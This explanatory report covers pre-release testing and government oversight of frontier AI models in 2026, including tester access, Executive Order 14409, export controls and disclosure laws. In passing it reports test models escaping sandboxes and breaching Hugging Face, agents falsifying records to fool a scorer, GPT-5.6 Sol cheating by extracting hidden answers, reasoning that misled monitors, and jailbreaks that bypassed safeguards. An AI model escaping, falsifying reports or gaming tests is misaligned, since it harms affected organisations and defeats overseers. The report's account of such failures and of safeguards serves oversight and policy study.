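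The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule addresses the failure of 27 June, when staff received an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the result is weaker evidence that it would catch something new.

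Anthropic paused its cyber tests and built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also sets out rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. They should:

- keep the test offline by default and verify this before every evaluation;
- ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test begins;
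- confirm that each task has a solution;
- state which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims that may be false;
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works, and end any run that goes beyond the limits.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning can still fail. When Anthropic tried new monitors on records of its incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

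AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also introducing live monitoring, adding checks that tasks are solvable, and auditing past tests for similar behaviour.

Testers also had to decide whom to tell, and when. Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the first three incidents. The two it could reach had not noticed the attacks. AISI contacted GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, before publishing its account. AISI also briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons. OpenAI's new response plan specifies who decides on notifying affected parties "where appropriate", which leaves the company some discretion.

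### Did the law require a report?

California's Senate Bill 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in, depending on how the law defines a "critical safety incident." Developers of frontier models have 15 days to report such an incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

Most of the definition requires serious harm, according to an analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly. It covers loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, that causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) explicitly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight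 and models that evade their developer's control. The Hugging Face break-in fits those descriptions, but the published accounts don't suggest harm on that scale.

The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception. But the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether that subverted OpenAI's monitoring and whether it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

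Under this law, a developer may have nothing to report if its model openly breaks into a company during a test without injuring anyone or causing enormous damage. This gap may not have covered OpenAI's case. Anthropic's incidents fit the definition even less well, because Anthropic says its models never tried to conceal what they had done.

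## Who runs the tests, and with what access?

Developers run most of the tests on their own models, and outside testers see only what a developer agrees to show them. Outside testers cannot stop a release by reporting a bad result.

| Tester | Who pays | What it may see | How long it gets | May it publish? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | The developer | Everything, including helpful-only versions, written reasoning and internal results | From training onwards | What the company approves | It can advise delay, but the leadership decides |
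| Contractors, such as Deloitte and Irregular | Usually the developer | What the contract covers, sometimes including a helpful-only version | Three days for Deloitte's test of Claude Opus 4 | Usually only with the developer's agreement | No |
| Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Donors, in METR's case | The model, and sometimes its written reasoning, a version without safeguards and some internal results | Ten business days for two of METR's tests in September 2026 | Yes, but the developer can often review the text first | No, but they can advise against it |
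| AISI | The UK government | Models before release, sometimes with safeguards off | Varies | Yes, and it often does | No |
| CAISI | The US government | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Varies | Yes, but it has published few results | Not under its agreements |

A developer's own staff can run tests that few outsiders could, but they work for a company that wants to sell the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a test of how well a helpful-only version could run a covert influence campaign. OpenAI now requires its most capable models to pass an alignment evaluation before employees may use them, so failing that evaluation is enough to block internal use.

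Contractors bring skills that the developer lacks, but they usually depend on the developer for their fee and for future work. They can still report unfavorable findings, as Deloitte did about Claude Opus 4.

### What METR may see and publish

METR runs on donations. It takes no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers, but the companies give it large amounts of free computing power. AISI is one of its funders and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice, so it is not wholly separate from governments either.

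METR's access differs from one model to the next. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire, according to METR (2026). For Opus 5.5 in September, METR had ten business days and used five tasks (METR, 2026). When METR reviews a company's written case for safety, it can see more of the internal evidence. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

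METR needed OpenAI's information because its own test of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no usable result. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. An outside tester in that position is mostly checking the developer's evidence.

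OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post about the model. Both sides understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

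METR had better terms for a pilot study in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models, and they could not veto METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But they could redact their own confidential information, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected its decisions. It avoided comparing the companies and dropped some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and had little bearing on its conclusions.

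Independent testers can also advise a developer not to release a model. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had fixed the problem, and released a later version.

Testers who wait until a model is public can work free of the developer's terms and influence, but their tests come too late to affect the release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which were partnerships with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are Chinese and open-weight.

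### The timetable for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 shows how little time and information outsiders may have.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 September | METR records its view of an early snapshot of the model |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House wants US agencies to test new models before AISI does |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed this |
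| 5 November | METR publishes a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases the model, and METR publishes its summary |
| December | AISI publishes some results from its own tests of a pre-release version |

METR based its assessment on access to the model, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It judged the snapshot to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It made that judgment 47 days before the release, and Anthropic may have changed the model in the meantime.

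Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before it appeared in the model's system card. The card came out the same day as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so outsiders could not have used METR's findings to argue for a delay. METR refers readers to its broader assessment of 5 November.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

The US government started with OpenAI and Anthropic, which agreed in August 2024 to let what is now CAISI test their models, according to MeriTalk. The agreements covered major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

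On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Officials were not blocking releases under the arrangement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other parts of government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

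The announcement names none of the models and gives no results. A few evaluations are public. In late 2024 CAISI, under its old name, and AISI published joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI later published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* mentions, and in July 2026 it and AISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. For most of the 40 evaluations, outsiders can't tell which model CAISI tested, what it found or whether the developer changed anything in response. The total shows that CAISI does a lot of testing, but it is poor evidence that the testing makes models safer.

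### How AISI lost access to new models

Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI before releasing it on 1 September 2026. This was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The model was available only to a set of US organisations.

The wider reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, wrote that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official had confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with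 partners. The official added that the developers were American companies and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Two days before the report, Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the Opus 5.5 release as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

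The security argument has some force, because whoever gets a model that can find unknown software flaws has a head start, and every extra tester could leak the model or its findings. But Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to more than 50 outside organisations in April, so it is hard to see why one allied government institute posed much additional risk.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes the reversal as restoring access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The administration and the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The report is consistent with AISI's tests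 of Mythos 5.2, which show that the institute received a pre-release version of that model.

AISI had no legal right to the models, so a request from another government was enough to end its access. Its staff, budget and legal powers had not changed, and it had no quarrel with the developers. Bloomberg has called it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, but that funding evidently did not protect its access. AISI needed a minister's help to regain it.

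Voluntary access can also fail in less dramatic ways. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that gets past the model's safeguards on a wide range of requests, after only six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But AISI could not properly test the final version, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had to take OpenAI's word that the fix worked. The other testers' results are some evidence that it did, although OpenAI ran those testing campaigns itself.

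CAISI's agreements are also voluntary, but the US government has power over American companies that the UK lacks. In June 2026, a US directive led Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models for all customers, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The administration restored access only after weeks of negotiation. A White House official nonetheless said that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

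### Government testers or independent ones?

Government testers can use classified information that private testers can't see, such as knowledge of nuclear weapons. Governments also employ people who attack and defend networks for a living, and don't depend on selling the model or pleasing a client. Semafor adds that a government may have good strategic reasons to keep private what it learns about offensive cyber abilities.

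That last point is also a reason for caution, because a government that wants a model for its own hackers or economy has interests besides safety. A government can also keep its testing methods secret, which prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. The White House did not plan to publish its framework for evaluating advanced models, and only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

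Testers can also face political pressure. Before the May agreements, CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, was reportedly forced out after four days. A director who can be removed that quickly has little protection when a finding is unwelcome, though his removal doesn't show that anyone altered a result.

Independent testers can publish, and no minister can dismiss them. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence even where it agreed with the company's conclusion. To protect commercial secrets, it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for the most sensitive work on unreleased models (METR, 2026). But it depends on developers for access much as AISI does, and it has no government to lobby on its behalf.

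Who should test depends partly on the danger. Details about biological weapons and cyberattacks are often too dangerous to publish, whoever finds them, so independent testers lose much of their advantage. Governments also have more of the necessary knowledge in these areas. The case for independent testers is stronger when testing whether a developer is losing control of its own models. Much of that evidence is commercially sensitive rather than classified, and the public has reason to want a check on both the company and the government. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of leading companies sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits".

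### Federally funded research centres as assessors

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the classified standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get the model. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu argues that nobody outside this process has the expertise and access to catch an error.

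Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint third-party assessors from among federally funded research and development centres, which work mainly for the government but are not part of it. Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that adding an assessor would take time and money but considers both manageable.

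She also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to models. A rejected company currently has no public standard it can use to challenge the decision.

The proposal would give the government a second technical opinion without spreading secrets widely. It would do less for independence from politics, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose and pay the centres that check the NSA's work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new centre of this kind that would sit under the Commerce Department and could compete with industry for staff. An assessor there would be further from the NSA, but still within the same administration. Neither arrangement would inform the public unless the assessors could publish something. For example, they could say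 whether they agreed with the NSA's decision on a model without revealing the classified threshold.

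## Why did the US government take up pre-release testing in 2026?

The US government took up pre-release testing mainly because officials feared that models like Claude Mythos Preview would help attackers break into American computer systems. CAISI had tested some models under voluntary agreements since 2024, but early government access to models became presidential policy only with Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took two of Anthropic's models off the market, which gave developers reason to doubt how voluntary the testing is.

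### From the March framework to the May draft

As late as March, the White House was trying to limit regulation of AI. On 20 March it published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of proposals for Congress that followed from a December 2025 executive order, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*. The proposals would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists national security among the other subjects covered, along with harm to children, scams and data centres. But the passage on security that the Congressional Research Service quotes is mild, recommending plans "to mitigate potential concerns" in consultation with industry.

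Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 18 days later but withheld it from the public because of its skill at attacking software. Just over six weeks later, on 21 May, President Trump was due to sign an order inviting developers to share new models with the government before release. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) attributed the order to concern that systems like Mythos could endanger national security and the economy. The National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy in the White House, would have designed the scheme with developers, according to sources cited in The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*.

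Trump called off the signing that day. He said that the US was leading China in AI and that the order "could have been a blocker", according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). Some of Nextgov's sources said the reason was that several technology executives could not attend the ceremony. Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, so accounts that date the signing to 21 May are wrong.

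The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine compared the draft order with the signed one and found only one substantive difference. The draft gave the government access for 90 days before release, and the signed order gives it up to 30. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that lobbying caused the cut.

Under the draft, a developer could have finished its next model before the 90-day review of its last one ended. In 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, gaps of 84 and 69 days.

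### What Executive Order 14409 does

The order's text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and others. The decision rests on a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities.
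2. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
3. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to create the benchmark and the framework, in consultation with White House offices and NIST.

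The order does not specify what the government will do with a model during the 30 days, or what should happen if it finds a danger. Officials could test the model, or use it defensively to look for flaws in government systems before attackers have it. The order also directs CISA to help federal agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they may have it before the public does.

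The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the order's threshold. The Congressional Research Service points to other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the agencies may draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump rescinded in January 2025.

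Section 3(c) of the order specifies that nothing in the section authorises the government to require a licence, permit or clearance before a developer releases a model. This means only that the order creates no such power. Section 5 preserves the authority agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon relied on some of that authority.

The order also moved the main decision from CAISI, which sometimes published its findings, to the NSA, which works largely in secret. In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order, according to Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal. Despite the pause, CAISI and AISI reported on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

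### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could have access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit, says the company had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

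The trigger was reportedly a way around Fable 5's safeguards found by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

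Press reports summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown describe the bypass as more serious, saying it made it possible to find unknown flaws and write working exploits. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the milder account. But Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic added a filter for this one technique and made some broader promises. The department is unlikely to have done so if it thought Fable 5's safeguards had failed in general.

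The letter gave a different reason, which was the fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Reuters saw a copy, and Dawn published its report as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). By 2 June Anthropic was extending access to about 200 organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The bypass may therefore explain why the letter covered Fable 5, and the worry about partners may explain why it covered Mythos 5.

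Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. This makes it harder to know how much of the decision was about the models.

It is also unclear what standard the government applied. The letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, the model passed a government test and was still recalled three days later. The government did not recall OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after AISI found a universal jailbreak for it, but that model was less capable and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem.

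### The legal basis of the controls

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited two grounds. The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power. The second was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in countries of concern.

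Both grounds depend on treating use of a model as an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives its answers, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it lacks that power now.

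Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the firm calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, because of that worry. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing partly that the government had exceeded its authority.

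### How Anthropic got the models back

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. His letter did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first. This order made some sense because the government could vet a list of institutions but not the general public.

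On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the diversion risks. He did not concede that the department had lacked the authority to impose them, so it could presumably send a similar letter again.

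Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, quotes Lutnick's terms. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models and future ones. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific:

- early access for government testers to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that come with them;
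- Anthropic staff to work alongside the testers;
- prompt reports of significant jailbreaks, and advance copies of its reports on threats;
- computing power for government tests and joint research.

Some of this was already happening, but after a dispute over a single bypass of one model, the government now had a promise that covered future models.

The new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

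Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The current proposal has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first two. It might score higher on the last, since many people ask a model to read code and fix it. The scale doesn't set the total score at which a government should act, which was the point in dispute in June.

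### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government also resisted the release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, but without a legal order. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June because Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. The source said that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

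Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, after telling the government which partners were taking part. The company said it did this at the government's request, and Fortune (2026) reports that it described the arrangement as voluntary. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else. OpenAI accepted the limit because it thought this was the surest way to release the model widely within weeks.

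CAISI then tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration, but a White House official disputed that description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

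The staged release lasted 13 days, so OpenAI lost little time. The episode is better evidence than Anthropic's case that the government was concerned about capability. OpenAI was not on bad terms with the administration as Anthropic was, yet officials reacted the same way once they thought its model was as strong as Mythos. A quarrel with one company can't explain this, though other explanations for the government's change of course remain possible.

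### The August framework

A White House official told Axios that the agencies finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the final version with a wider group of companies. They did not publish it, and outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended those meetings.

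According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and only a few employees can access them. Officials from several parts of the administration review the models. The officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release, which should reduce the risk of testing one checkpoint and releasing a stronger one.

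The framework leaves out open models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. If that is still so, it would not cover Amazon's Ergo. This is a large gap, since developers can't recall open models. But including open models might not have helped much with the strongest ones, since Chinese companies make most of them and have little reason to give their models to the NSA.

The order requires secrecy only for the benchmark. That secrecy is justified because a public list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA would help attackers, and developers could train a model to do badly on those particular tests. These reasons do not justify hiding the procedure. An official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said, of unclassified things in general, that this did not mean the administration was "going to broadcast them to everyone".

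Secrecy also favours the companies that previewed the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not learn the evaluation criteria, the identity of the trusted partners or the reasons for any decision.

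Even companies that knew the framework found it unclear. In September, sources told Axios that they still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models or which models were covered (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). One said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies that they would know one when they made it. As of 10 September, the White House had still not published the text, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

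### The lawsuit over secrecy

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the framework. It sued them in federal court in Washington on 1 September. It wants the framework's text, the names and terms of the participants, the criteria for choosing trusted partners and the claimed legal authority. It does not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold.

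In its motion for a preliminary injunction (2026), Protect Democracy asked the court to order the agencies to process its requests quickly. It argued that the information goes out of date with each new model that passes through the review. It also cited a deadline in Congress. In July the White House had launched GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse the order had called for to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Companies that share information about these flaws rely on legal protections that were due to expire on 30 September, and Protect Democracy wanted legislators to see how the programme worked before deciding whether to renew the protections.

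Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) supports rigorous testing of frontier models but objects to the hidden rules. The group's suit does not challenge the review itself, so the government can keep reviewing models as before even if the group wins. A win would get the group faster processing and perhaps documents.

The administration continued to influence access to models into the autumn, when it briefly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request covered every new frontier model, which suggests that US testing before release had become routine for the two companies. The testing did not stop them from releasing very capable models, such as GPT-6 Astra in September and Mythos 5.2 in November.

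### Did voluntary testing become licensing?

A licensing regime requires developers to get permission before releasing a model and penalizes those who release one without it. The administration denies that it has created such a regime, pointing to the order's disclaimer and describing all testing and meetings as voluntary. A source told Axios that the government is involved because it wants to be sure that models this powerful have adequate safeguards. A Commerce Department spokesman stressed that the department had settled its concerns about Anthropic in two weeks.

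The denial is accurate about the order but not about the letter of 12 June, which imposed a licence requirement and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking it. The requirement formally covered only exports and came after the models were released. But Anthropic could not serve Americans without also serving foreigners, so in practice the company needed the government's consent to offer the models to anyone.

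GPT-5.6 is a less clear case. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had to decide while the government was keeping its main competitor's best public model off the market. Davis Wright Tremaine had warned that officials might use early access to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions, and the request looks much like a soft mandate. The claim that the scheme is voluntary would be more credible if some developer had refused such a request and released its model on time without suffering for it.

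Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the result "an ad hoc licensing regime". He argues that companies remain nominally free to release their models, but that their freedom increasingly depends on meeting standards that officials devise in secret and enforce at their discretion. He thinks the Commerce Department strong-armed Anthropic into changing its safety measures. His account is a fair description of June and early July. It is harder to judge whether it still holds under the August framework, because the public can't see whether reviews always end on time and never change a release. If so, they would be a much lighter burden than what Anthropic went through.

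Anthropic objects to how the government acted, but agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. In its statement of 12 June, the day it lost two of its products, it wrote that this should happen through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". After the controls ended, it called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this proposal, because a large company with many safety staff would find such rules easier to meet than a small rival would, but the power it asked for could also be used against its own products.

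Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, is more concerned about volatility and allies. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, but the export controls blocked that access days later. Chatham House argues that denying allies and foreign safety institutes access to such models weakens the shared evidence they would need in a crisis. It also points out that restrictions just before release do not slow the development of stronger models. A developer may have a dangerous model on its servers for months before any government review begins, and during that time the model could already be stolen or escape.

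The one real advantage of the informal approach is speed. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5 came out, while Congress could have taken years to pass a law. But a licensing statute would normally include published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal, and Anthropic had none of these in June. A statute could also bind developers that refuse to cooperate, whereas the present scheme mainly covers companies that were already willing to let the government test their models.

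## What do laws require of testing before release?

Most frontier AI laws require developers to publish how they test for catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. No law in force in December 2026 bans the release of a model for scoring above a set level on tests of dangerous capabilities. The European Union comes closest to requiring worst-case tests, and it can order a model off the market. American states can fine a developer but not block a release, and the UK has no law on the subject.

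| Law or proposal | Which developers? | Must they test? | Who checks? | What do they publish? | Can the state stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Those training models with over 10^26 operations; most duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | As their own framework says | State officials, mostly afterwards | Framework, and a report on each new model | No |
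| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | As their own framework says | State officials, mostly afterwards | Framework | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | As their own framework says | Independent auditors, yearly from 2028 | Framework | No |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Yes, with state-of-the-art methods | The EU's AI Office, and outside evaluators under the Code | Summaries where needed; the full report goes to the AI Office | Yes |
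| US, FRONTIER Act (bill) | Those training models with over 10^26 operations, in three tiers | As their framework says, within federal minimum rules | Auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest | Framework, model reports and redacted audits | Yes, in an emergency |
| US, SAFE AI Act (outline) | Frontier developers | No bill text yet | Outside reviewers | No bill text yet | Yes, in an emergency |
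| UK | None | No | AISI, by agreement | Nothing | No |
| China (in force; wider standards planned) | Providers of public services that could sway opinion | Yes, mainly for content | Government regulators | Regulators list the registered services | Yes, by refusing registration |

### State laws in the US

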